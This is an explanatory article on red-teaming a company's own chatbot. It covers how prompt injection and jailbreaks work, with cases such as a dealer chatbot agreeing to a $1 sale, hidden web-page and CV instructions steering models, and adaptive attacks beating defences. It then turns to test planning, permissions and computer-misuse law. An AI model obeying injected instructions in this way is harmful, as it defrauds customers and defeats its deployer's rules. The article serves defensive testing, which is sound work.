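# Red-teaming your own chatbot: how tests are run, whose permission they need, and what attack games teach

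## What a chatbot product is and how it can be attacked

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system, with permission, to find its faults so that somebody can fix them. Armies did it first, computer-security teams adopted it from them, and organisations that offer chatbots to customers now do it too. A support chatbot may give one customer another customer's address or promise a refund that the company does not offer, and nobody can predict from its code how it will answer every question.

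A chatbot product is the whole deployed application that customers use. It includes a language model, the model's instructions and data, the functions it can call, its filters and the ordinary software that connects them. The language model, which is the part people usually have in mind, is a program that takes in text and generates a continuation one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An attacker can target any part of the product.

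Suppose a fictitious shop runs a support chatbot on its website. The chatbot reads the shop's help pages, looks up orders and can refund up to £50. The shop rents the chatbot's underlying model from a second company and runs its own software in a third company's cloud.

### One message, there and back

A customer tells a chatbot that her kettle arrived broken, gives an order number and asks for a refund. Several things happen before she sees an answer.

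1. The shop's software receives the message and runs it through an input filter, which can block or alter it.
2. The software adds the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that go to the model with every conversation. These tell the model to stick to shop business, to refund only damaged or missing goods and never to refund more than £50.
3. A search program finds help pages that match the question and copies out the passage on returns. Engineers call this step retrieval.
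4. The software joins the instructions, the help-page passage and the customer's message into one long text and sends it to the model.
5. The model's first output is a short request to run the order lookup with the customer's number. Such a function is a tool. The model cannot open the order database itself, so the shop's software runs the lookup, pastes the order record onto the end of the long text and sends everything back.
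6. The model now generates a request to refund £32, and the shop's payment code carries it out.
7. The model generates a reply, an output filter checks it, and the customer reads that her money is on its way.

The input and output filters are guardrails, meaning checks outside the model's own training that block or alter what passes through them. The model only produces text. Ordinary software looks things up and makes payments based on what that text contains.

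### Why instructions and data look alike

The weakness arises at the fourth step. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a model's input as a single continuous stream of tokens, containing system instructions, user messages and retrieved pages one after another. Developers divide the stream with role tags, which label text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. Training is supposed to teach the model to rank the system prompt above the user, and to treat tool output as information, never as instructions. But this ranking is a learned tendency that no separate mechanism enforces.

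Older software had a similar problem and solved it. Many websites used to build database commands by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, the language that databases execute, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could delete a table. The fix was to send the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022), a software developer, named prompt injection after this attack and hoped for a similar fix. In April 2023 he added that such a fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model has no such distinction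 inside it and only ever predicts the next token.

Ye and colleagues tested how much the tags achieve. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity while it processed identical passages under different role tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they put an entire conversation about gardening inside user tags. The classifiers still gave passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text, so style outweighed the tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, success rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. That is a correlation, but a rewording experiment supports a causal reading. When the researchers kept an attack's argument but removed its imitated style, average success fell from 61% to 10%.

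### Injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is input text that makes a model set aside its developer's instructions. In direct injection, the user types that text. An early example involved a Twitter bot that a recruitment start-up released in September 2022 to answer any post about remote work. Willison records that users soon got it to recite its own instructions and promise to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. Promptfoo's *LLM red teaming* reports that a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a 2024 Tahoe for $1 after a user gave it a new objective. At the invented shop, a customer could similarly write a message that gets the model to request a refund for a kettle that arrived intact. Players of attack games do much the same when they try to get a purpose-built chatbot to reveal a secret. Direct injection can also happen by accident. OWASP, which publishes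 widely used lists of software risks, includes cases in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* where a user unknowingly types something that makes the model behave in unintended ways.

In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in a document, web page or email that the model reads, so the attacker doesn't have to use the chatbot and the user may be the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and showed it working on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. Invisible instructions on a web page could steer the chatbot when a user opened that page with Bing Chat in the browser's sidebar. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, which leads a recruiter's model to approve the applicant for interview.

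Whether the shop is exposed depends on who can write the text its model reads. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) treats all external data as untrusted, including retrieved documents and the results of tool calls. Help pages that only staff can edit carry little risk. But if customers can comment on a help page and the search program copies the comments too, a stranger's comment can enter another customer's conversation and direct that person to a fake refund site. Order records should also be treated as untrusted, because a customer may have typed the delivery note.

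A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content that its safety training or rules forbid, such as instructions for making a drug. Specialists disagree about whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP classes it as one, as did a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Willison (2024), in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*, says the taxonomy got this wrong, and he insists in a separate post that the two are different. He reserves "injection" for attacks that exploit the joining of trusted and untrusted text, and "jailbreaking" for attacks on the model's built-in safety filters, according to the definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*.

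For an organisation that deploys somebody else's model, Willison's division is more useful because it sorts attacks by who can fix them. The shop can rewrite its system prompt and restrict its tools, but it cannot retrain the model, and OWASP notes that effective prevention of jailbreaks requires continuing updates to the model's training. A single message can fall into both categories. For example, a customer who gets the shop's chatbot to write racist abuse has broken both the shop's rules and the model maker's.

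Testers also need to agree in advance on which rule an attack has to break, as an episode in June 2026 shows. The US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the government's report, said that Fable 5 had refused to review some code for security issues but complied when testers asked it to fix the code. She did not consider this a bypass, because defenders need such a model to repair faulty code. Willison (2026) collects the statements in *16 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* and agrees with her.

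### What guardrails add

Guardrails help. Willison reports that in Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 scored 71% at preventing injection attacks without safeguards and 89% with them, which still leaves about one attack in nine. Determined attackers do far better because they can adjust their text after each refusal. Willison's *Prompt injection* (2025) describes how Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used this approach against 12 published defences. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates for most of the defences were near zero in the original reports. A shop's customers will seldom try as hard as paid researchers, but a trick that yields money is worth some effort, and anyone who finds one can share it.

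Filters that look for known attack phrases are especially weak because, as David C observes, an attacker can rephrase without limit. He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its own. On this view, the designer should ask what the worst outcome would be if the attacker could operate the tools directly, and then limit the tools with ordinary code. A successful injection can remove the shop's £50 refund ceiling if it exists only as a sentence in the system prompt, but no wording can override a refund function that rejects any larger amount. An attacker could still collect £50 many times unless the function also checks what the shop has already refunded on each order.

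Willison quotes a rule of thumb from Meta for quickly gauging exposure. Within one session, an AI agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. If it needs all three, a person should supervise it. The shop's chatbot has all three, because strangers write to it, it reads order records and it pays out money.

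### Faults in the ordinary software

Some of the worst failures require no trick. Suppose the shop's order lookup accepts any order number and returns the record without checking who is asking. A customer who mistypes one digit then receives a stranger's name and address. The model followed its instructions, and the fault is a missing access check, a flaw websites had long before chatbots. A programmer can fix it with a few lines of code that work every time, which is much better than adding a sentence about privacy to the system prompt.

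Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, use cases like these to argue that testers should not separate conventional red-teaming from AI red-teaming. Most AI systems consist of one or more models inside many layers of traditional software, and attackers target whichever part is weakest. Yet published research rarely combines the two kinds of testing. The review they draw on covered 69 papers on conventional red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the conventional papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported exploiting the ordinary software around the model.

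They also set out the opposing view, that AI differs so much from other software that the habits of computer security would impose the wrong structure on a young field. This view is partly right, because security bugs in ordinary code usually come from an isolated mistake that a small change can fix, while many known weaknesses of models have no known fix. But this difference affects how faults are repaired, and is no reason to leave half the product untested. Sinha and colleagues add that individually safe parts can combine into an unsafe system, and that proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. Without such controls, a chatbot whose model can be confused could not be defended.

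### From war games to wrong answers

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency set up red teams to probe the security of classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of specialists for similar work. In all these settings, the red side played a hostile opponent.

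Red teaming took on a broader meaning when it was applied to AI. Majumdar and colleagues cite a definition for language models under which participants help to uncover "incorrect or harmful behaviors". A chatbot can give incorrect answers without being attacked. Greshake and colleagues point to unsettling outputs and factual mistakes that Bing Chat and other search chatbots produced early on without any adversarial prompting. Sinha and colleagues note that conventional red teams worry mainly about economic or reputational damage to an organisation, whereas teams that test AI also look for psychological harm to users.

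Majumdar and colleagues think red-teaming has become too narrow. They complain that testers concentrate on the model and collect clever "gotcha" results, when they should ask what the organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions. Most customers who use a company's support chatbot are not attacking it, so a red team that only imitates attackers will miss the failures those customers are most likely to meet.

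The standard example of such a failure is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the site, where the policy excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction on 17 November. The following February an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay the claim.

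Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

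Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of program the chatbot was, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular. A similar failure could easily happen at the invented shop. If the shop's help page allows returns for 30 days and its chatbot tells a customer 90, a filter for malicious input won't catch the error, because the customer asked an honest question. A tester would find the error by asking about returns in a dozen ordinary ways and comparing each answer with the help page.

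## Planning a test: goals, people and instructions

Before testing its chatbot, a shop needs to decide which harms it most wants to prevent, so that it can divide its testers' time sensibly. A tester who asks about returns in a dozen ordinary ways will find different faults from one who tries to steal refunds, and a shop that can spare a few people for a week has to split their time between tasks like these.

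### Working back from harm

In January 2025, Microsoft's AI red team published a scheme for describing attacks. It drew on more than 80 operations, covering over 100 products, that the team had carried out by October 2024. The scheme breaks an attack into five parts:

- the system, which is the product under test
- the actor, the person whom the testers imitate, who may be a criminal or a customer who means no harm
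- the tactics and techniques, which are the stages of the attack and the methods for each stage
- the weakness that lets the attack work
- the impact, which is the harm that follows

In the attack through the shop's help pages, the actor is a fraudster who plants an instruction in a customer comment. He uses this indirect injection to get a link into the chatbot's answer, and then a fake refund site to collect card details. The attack depends on two weaknesses: the search program copies customers' comments, and the output filter allows links to outside sites. The impact is that a customer loses money. Setting the attack out this way shows the shop two weaknesses it can fix, and it should probably fix both in case one repair fails.

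Microsoft's team advises testers to start from the impact and work back to the attacks that could cause it. A tester who starts from a technique, such as a newly published jailbreak, learns whether it works on this model, but a successful attack may not affect the shop or its customers. Starting from an impact such as "a stranger learns a customer's address" soon leads the tester to the order lookup, where a plain request may be enough. Indicator, an online publication that teaches red teaming to beginners, similarly has testers define the harms first, then build personas to play, and only then collect prompts.

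For the invented shop, working back from harm might produce this table.

| Harm | Actor | Route to test | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger learns a customer's name and address | A customer who mistypes, or a thief who guesses order numbers | Ask about orders that belong to other test accounts | High |
| The shop pays refunds that it does not owe | A dishonest customer | Direct injection, and repeated claims on one order | High |
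| A customer relies on a wrong returns policy | An ordinary customer | Honest questions in many wordings, checked against the help page | High |
| A customer enters card details on a fake refund site | A fraudster who comments on help pages | Indirect injection through a comment | High if the search program copies comments, otherwise low |
| The chatbot writes racist abuse | A prankster | Jailbreak | Medium |
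| An outsider reads the system prompt | A competitor or a hobbyist | Direct injection | Low |

The priorities are judgements. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, a guide for companies that build products on a language model, suggests weighing how severe a harm is and where it is more likely to arise. The wrong returns policy ranks high because any customer who asks an honest question can trigger it, and Air Canada had to pay for a similar mistake. The system prompt ranks low, assuming it contains nothing secret. If it contains a password, that row moves to the top.

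Working back from a harm is possible only if someone has already thought of it. Microsoft therefore recommends an open-ended first round, in which testers explore and record anything problematic. The organisation then turns the results into a list of harms for testers to use in later rounds, and adds to it as new harms appear.

### Who tests and who repairs

Microsoft's guide recommends a mixed team. Security specialists look for jailbreaks and try to extract the system prompt. Experts in the product's field, such as doctors for a chatbot used by health care providers, look for mistakes that only they would recognise. Ordinary users who didn't help build the product find problems that its developers no longer notice. At the shop, the most valuable field expert may be a returns clerk, who will immediately know that 90 days is wrong.

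The languages used in testing also matter. Microsoft reports that its red team speaks 17 languages, which helps it catch problems specific to a region. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) includes an example from a test of a Japanese car maker's chatbot. When testers asked in English about the legal blood alcohol limit, the chatbot answered with the law of English-speaking countries, a problem that testing only in Japanese would have missed.

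The choice of testers also affects which faults a test finds. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six exercises that organisations had described publicly. Testers recruited from crowdworking sites or live events had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to one type of harm because it was easy to produce. Subject experts had fewer limits on their time and explored their chosen risks in more detail. Because the experts had both more expertise and more time, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The shop should assign each tester a row of the table, because otherwise they may all spend their time on an easy fault, such as getting the chatbot to swear.

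Deciding whether the testers should come from inside the organisation is harder. Feffer and colleagues note that an internal team may never recommend stopping a launch, because it has conflicting interests, while an outside team may recommend it but lack the power to enforce it. NIST, the US standards institute, suggests independent evaluations in proportion to the risk. For a chatbot that can refund £50, a colleague from another department and a few days of a consultant's time might be enough. A bank whose chatbot moves customers' savings should pay for more.

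Organisations often separate testing from repair. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. OWASP describes a similar division, in which other teams close the gaps the red team finds. One reason to separate the work is that a programmer who tests her own refund function will mostly try the cases she thought of when she wrote it. Another is that somebody who has to repair every fault he finds has a reason to find fewer.

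The disadvantage is that a finding can end up with nobody responsible for fixing it. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that a dedicated team of defenders work with the red team throughout a product's life, and they warn that testing without a process for turning findings into repairs is "performative". A small organization without enough staff for two teams can still name an owner for every repair and have a different person repeat the attack afterwards.

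### What to tell the testers

According to Microsoft's guide, instructions should explain:

- the purpose of the round and the features to test
- how to get access
- what kinds of problem to look for
- how long to spend
- how to record results
- whom to ask for help

A shared spreadsheet is often enough for the records. Each entry needs the date, the input, the output and, if the system provides one, an identifier that lets others find the exchange. Testers can read one another's entries to get ideas and avoid duplicating work.

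Narrow instructions can steer testers towards problems the organisation already expects, while vague ones may lead them to find little that matters for the actual product. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tried to measure how much this choice matters. They reviewed 228 published exercises and methods (38 manual and 190 automated) and identified thirteen ways the instructions varied, including their length, how precisely they name a risk, whether they give examples and whether they define harm. One exercise asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each.

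The researchers then ran a simulation. They took the instructions from five real exercises by organisations such as Anthropic and Meta, and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed also named instructions for making the poison ricin. This produced 45 instruction sets. The same model then wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. A separate model judged the responses, and 20,812 were usable. All the attackers were models, so the study contains no direct evidence about human testers.

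| Property of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the risk | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

The effect of detail differed greatly between harms. More detail steadily reduced success for physical harm and for harm to people's autonomy. The overall success rate partly recovered at the highest level of detail only because of psychological harm, for which the most detailed instructions worked best. On GLM-5.2, the largest target model, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only about 5% when they named loss of life or ricin. The researchers attribute this to naming a heavily guarded topic, which triggers refusals. But their measure also counts mild and severe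 harms alike, so vague instructions may succeed more often partly because they lead to milder harms.

Some of these comparisons are weaker than others. The researchers chose the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves, so those comparisons are true experiments. The examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways that may have caused the effect. The four properties together explained only about 6% of the variation in outcomes. A second run, with a stronger commercial model as the attacker, produced the same main patterns, but it used the same original instructions and so has the same problem.

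These findings may not all apply to people. Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions reduced the models' success because they may trigger safety refusals. A returns clerk has no such safety training, and she needs a definition of a wrongful refund because without it she and the security specialist may disagree about whether an attack worked. Examples are more likely to help people as they helped the models, by giving them something to imitate, but people who imitate may also stop exploring. That is a reason to save examples for the second round, after the open-ended one.

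For a planner, the most useful result is that changing the kind of harm the instructions asked for shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. So if a test finds few faults in some area, the instructions may be part of the reason. The researchers conclude that a report should include the instructions, or at least describe them, since readers can't interpret a success rate without knowing what testers were trying to do.

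Feffer and colleagues reviewed some of the outputs of automated attacks themselves and encountered stories of murder, abuse and self-harm. They warn that people who review automated tests face similar exposure to those who attack by hand. Majumdar and colleagues note that such work can cause psychological harm and reduce productivity. At the shop, the risk comes mainly from the row on racist abuse. The shop should tell testers what that row involves before they accept it, let them refuse, and avoid giving it to the person the abuse would target. Microsoft also suggests a content warning on any report that reproduces such material, because managers will read it too.

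### When to test

Microsoft's guide recommends testing both the underlying model and the finished application, before and after protective measures are in place. If an injection works when the shop's rented model is tested alone but fails on the complete chatbot, one of the shop's own measures is stopping it, and an engineer who later removes that measure to speed up replies will make the chatbot vulnerable again. If the injection works on both, the measures don't stop that attack. Microsoft also advises testing through the interface that customers use as much as possible, because that most closely resembles real use.

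A test before launch describes only the product that existed that week. As Microsoft observes, AI applications change routinely. NIST suggests evaluation before deployment and on an ongoing basis, and OWASP advises testing again after each repair as well as at regular intervals. The shop can decide how much to repeat by looking at what has changed:

- After a change to the system prompt, testers repeat the earlier attacks and the ordinary questions about policy. A sentence that fixes one answer can spoil another.
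- After a change of model, they repeat everything. The model's habit of ranking the system prompt above the user comes from training, and a new model has had different training.
- A new tool or a new source of text sends the planners back to the table of harms. If the chatbot gains the ability to change a delivery address, for instance, a thief can redirect a parcel, and no earlier test will have covered that.

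Another company supplies the model, so the shop also has to find out when the model changes. NIST suggests keeping an inventory of AI systems that records the versions of their underlying models. If the supplier updates its model without notice, the shop will need regular tests as well.

Majumdar and colleagues want red-teaming at each of seven stages in an AI system's life, starting long before there is anything to attack: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all, and what the system must never be allowed to do. The shop might realise that an ordinary web form could handle refunds, with the £50 limit in code, while the chatbot only answered questions. That would remove the danger of an injection triggering a refund, and would cost less than any test. At retirement, the team asks what happens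 to stored data, which for a support chatbot would include old conversations containing customers' addresses.

They concede that their programme would be hard to coordinate, and that computer security practices may not transfer fully to probabilistic systems. A small company is unlikely to run seven rounds of red-teaming. But a meeting before the design is fixed takes an afternoon and can prevent faults that a later test would only discover.

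### What guidance and law expect of a deployer

Much official guidance addresses companies that train models, and an organisation that rents one has to pick out the parts that apply to it. NIST's profile for generative AI says so directly: its suggested actions for developers may not be relevant to deployers, and each organisation should decide according to its own use. Several actions in the profile concern misuse of highly capable models, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, and the shop can leave most of that to its supplier. Other suggestions suit a deployer well. NIST suggests that organisations:

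- anticipate threats before they occur
- define which kinds of request the application should refuse
- set minimum thresholds for approving a launch
- keep records of tests
- make sure that they can switch the system off

OWASP divides testing into four areas. Model evaluation looks for weaknesses in the model itself, and implementation testing covers the prompts, guardrails and retrieved data around it. System evaluation covers the ordinary software and the suppliers, while runtime analysis examines how people and other programs interact with the chatbot in use. The shop can work on all four, although it will learn less about the model than the company that trained it. It can't follow all of OWASP's advice. OWASP tells testers to investigate a model's internal structure, down to the number of layers, which a customer of a commercial model usually can't see. The advice to start with applications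 that are critical to the business or handle sensitive data, and expand from there, is more practical. OWASP also warns that AI red-teaming has limited value in an organisation that hasn't established secure software development.

The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing only for general-purpose models with systemic risk, as Indicator notes. The duty falls on the company that makes such a model, so a shop does not take it on merely by renting the model for customer support.

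The Act sets separate duties for high-risk uses, which include screening job applicants, so the recruiter in the earlier example, whose model reads CVs, would need to prepare for them. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Many compliance guides still give the old date of August 2026.

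A contract can require a test even where the law does not. OWASP cites Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, under which start-ups must red-team for security problems, copyright issues and abusive content, among other harms. A company that builds on somebody else's model should read its supplier's terms before deciding that testing is optional.

### Security theatre and the written plan

None of this guarantees that a test will change anything. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues argued that organisations and regulators were presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk, and that this came close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They examined six cases, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Every test found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. In half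 of the cases, the organisers published no specific examples of the harmful behaviour. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developers had dealt with the problems, because there were no standards for reporting what had improved.

The absence of cancelled launches proves little by itself, because a developer that repairs a serious fault and then releases the product has used the test properly. The researchers could see only what organisations chose to publish. They also found that in all six cases red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The cases all date from 2023 or earlier, so they are poor evidence of what companies do now. But the objection to vague goals and missing follow-up still applies to any test that has them.

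Feffer and colleagues responded with a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after a test. Which version is under test? How much risk is acceptable? Do the testers have resources similar to a real attacker's? Who will make the repairs, and how will anyone know that they worked? The shop could answer them in a plan of about a page:

- The test covers the version due to launch next month. The plan records the model version, the system prompt and the filters.
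- A security consultant takes the rows on refunds, fake sites and the system prompt. Two returns clerks take the policy questions, four colleagues from other departments use the chatbot as customers would, and a volunteer takes the row on abuse. The consultant has five days and the others have one day each.
- The launch stops if any tester obtains another customer's record, a refund above £50 or a second refund for the same item. Ordinary code should prevent these every time, so a single case is enough.
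- For wrong policy answers, the shop sets an acceptable error rate before the test starts. It cannot expect zero from a language model, and a manager who sees the results first will be tempted to choose a rate that the chatbot has already achieved.
- The head of web development owns repairs to the code, and the head of customer service owns the help pages and the system prompt. The consultant repeats every successful attack after the repair.
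- The final report states what nobody tested, which in this case is every language except English.

The two rules about launching are the most important for answering the criticism that red-teaming is just for show. They follow NIST's suggestion to set minimum thresholds for a "go/no-go" decision. A written threshold can't force a manager to delay a launch, but anyone who ignores it has to overrule the company's own rule. Without one, a team can find a dozen faults, call them useful lessons and launch on schedule.

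The plan also needs written authorisation before anyone sends the first attack. The shop can give permission for its own software, but the model and the cloud servers belong to other companies.

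## Whose permission a test needs

A shop usually owns only part of its chatbot. In the invented shop's case, other companies supply the model and the servers, a payment company handles the refunds, and the order records describe customers who don't know about the test. An attack can reach something that belongs to each of them, but the shop can give permission only on its own behalf.

In 2019, two testers from the security firm Coalfire entered a courthouse in Dallas County, Iowa, at night. The state's court administration had hired the firm to try to break into courthouses, and the testers carried a letter of authorisation. But the county owned the building and had not agreed to the test, so the two men spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges a few months later.

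### Who can authorise what

| Layer | Who controls it | What the shop can authorise alone | What needs someone else's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application: system prompt, filters, search program, refund function | The shop | Any attack on its own code and instructions | Nothing, unless a contractor runs part of it |
| Underlying model | The model provider | Attempts to break the shop's own rules through the normal interface | Attempts to break the provider's safety rules, copy the model or evade its usage limits |
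| Cloud host | The cloud company | Tests of the shop's own servers, within the host's published rules | Flooding, and anything aimed at the host itself |
| Connected services: payments, courier, help-desk software | Each supplier | Calls to a supplier's test version, if its terms allow them | Attacks on the supplier's live system |
| Customers' data | The shop, within data-protection law | Access by named testers for a stated purpose | Any use beyond that purpose may need a fresh legal basis |

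One attack can fall under several rows. Suppose a tester tries to talk the chatbot into a refund above £50. The limit is the shop's own rule, so the shop can let anyone attack it. But every message passes through the model provider's servers, so the provider's terms govern how the tester attacks. If the attack works, the payment company receives a false refund request and will process it as real unless the shop has connected a test account.

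Willison's distinction between injection and jailbreaks also helps identify whose permission a test needs, because whoever can fix a rule can usually permit an attack on it. The shop can approve an attempt to get round its refund policy, but it can't give the provider's permission for an attempt to get instructions for making a drug.

Permission also has to come from someone at the shop with the authority to give it. A developer may be able to give a consultant a password but have no authority to let her attack the payment code. A director should sign, or someone to whom a director has delegated the decision in writing.

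### "Without authorization" in American law

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Congress passed it in 1986, when only about 2,000 computers were connected to the internet, according to *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) by EFF, a digital-rights group that wants the law narrowed. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Congress left the first phrase undefined. It defined the second as using authorised access to obtain or alter information that a person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter", so the definition depends on what "entitled" means.

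For years, courts disagreed about how broadly to read this law. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and others, 2020) describes two readings. Under the broad reading, a person allowed to query a machine-learning system commits a crime by using it in a way the owner forbids. Under the narrow one, the person commits a crime only by getting past a technological barrier to reach additional information. The difference matters to anyone testing a chatbot, because a website's terms can forbid almost anything, including making false statements.

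In *Sandvig v. Sessions*, academic researchers challenged the broad reading in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. They planned to test whether employment websites discriminated by race and gender by giving the sites false information, which the sites' terms prohibited. In March 2020 the court concluded that merely breaking a website's terms in this way was not a crime under the Act.

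The Supreme Court took up the issue in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. His department allowed searches only for police work. By six votes to three, the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to enter that database and the Act did not cover improper reasons for doing so. A person exceeds authorised access by entering areas of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or databases. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, in which a person either can or cannot enter a given area.

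A footnote left open whether a gate must be technological, such as a password check, or can also be a contract or written policy. On 19 May 2022 the Justice Department addressed part of this uncertainty by publishing a policy that its own prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. Bradbury explains in *Hacking the CFAA* that good faith means testing, investigating or correcting security flaws without harming individuals or the public, and using the results primarily to improve security. Breaking a website's terms is also not enough for a prosecution under the policy.

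As the attorney Cathy Gellis told Bradbury, the policy doesn't change the law. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, and a company that has suffered enough loss can still sue under the Act. A later administration could also withdraw the policy. Permission from the owner protects a tester much better, because a tester who has it is not acting "without authorization".

### Consent in British law

Parliament passed Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* in response to the acquittal of two hackers. In the mid-1980s, Robert Schifreen watched somebody type a username and password at a trade show. He and Steve Gold then got into Prestel, BT's early online service, and read the Duke of Edinburgh's message box. *Computer Misuse Act Conundrums* (Raywood, 2019) recounts that prosecutors charged them with forgery, and the House of Lords upheld their acquittal because "dishonestly gaining access" to a data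 bank "by a trick" was not a crime.

The offence in section 1 of the Act has three elements. A person must cause a computer to perform a function, intending to secure access to a program or data. The access must be unauthorised, and the person must know this at the time. The offence does not require damage or a defeated password.

Under the Act, access is unauthorised if a person neither controls access of that kind nor has consent from somebody who does. In 1999, the House of Lords applied this to an American Express employee who was allowed to open the accounts assigned to her but opened others. Her permission did not cover those. The Lords needed to ask only what her employer had agreed to, whereas a court following *Van Buren* would have had to ask whether any gate kept her out of the other accounts. Similarly, the shop's customers have consent to look up their own orders, and a customer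 who knowingly uses the chatbot to read a stranger's order has gone beyond that consent.

British law has no general defence for well-meaning testers. Raywood describes the case of Daniel Cuthbert, a security practitioner who donated to a disaster appeal online, began to suspect that the site was fake, and altered its web address to see how it would respond. The site was real, his test set off an alarm, and he was convicted under the Computer Misuse Act.

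Reform of the Act has been under discussion for years. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence for researchers who meet certain safeguards. On 24 February 2026 an opposition spokesman, Ben Spencer, proposed requiring a review of whether one was needed, as recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). Computer Weekly reported that the government then announced changes to the Act in the King's Speech on 13 May. By late July, peers were still pressing for reform, and the government expected to include it in a forthcoming National Security Bill, according to *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* by CyberUp, an industry campaign for a broad defence.

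The defence may turn out to be very narrow. People briefed on the plans told the author of The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, published in May 2026, that it would:

- cover only the scanning of systems connected to the internet
- require researchers to stop as soon as they identified a weakness, before confirming that it was real
- apply only to British nationals with a particular accreditation, which about 300 people held
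- require those people to carry out the tests personally

These sources were unnamed, and the Home Office said it was still refining its proposal. But if the plan stays in this form, it won't help an uninvited chatbot tester. Sending a chatbot persuasive messages isn't scanning, and a tester can't learn whether an injection works without trying it.

### Is talking a chatbot out of its rules a break-in?

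Anyone may open the shop's website and message its chatbot. If a customer persuades the chatbot to do something forbidden, has the customer accessed a computer without authorisation, or only misused a service open to everyone?

Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that some prompt injection is unauthorised access under the CFAA. He is a law professor at the University of Arkansas, and he uses "prompt injection" broadly enough to include what this reference calls jailbreaks. His argument has several steps:

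1. *Van Buren* asks whether a technological gate keeps someone out of part of a computer.
2. Developers write code that determines which content a model may produce, and this code is such a gate.
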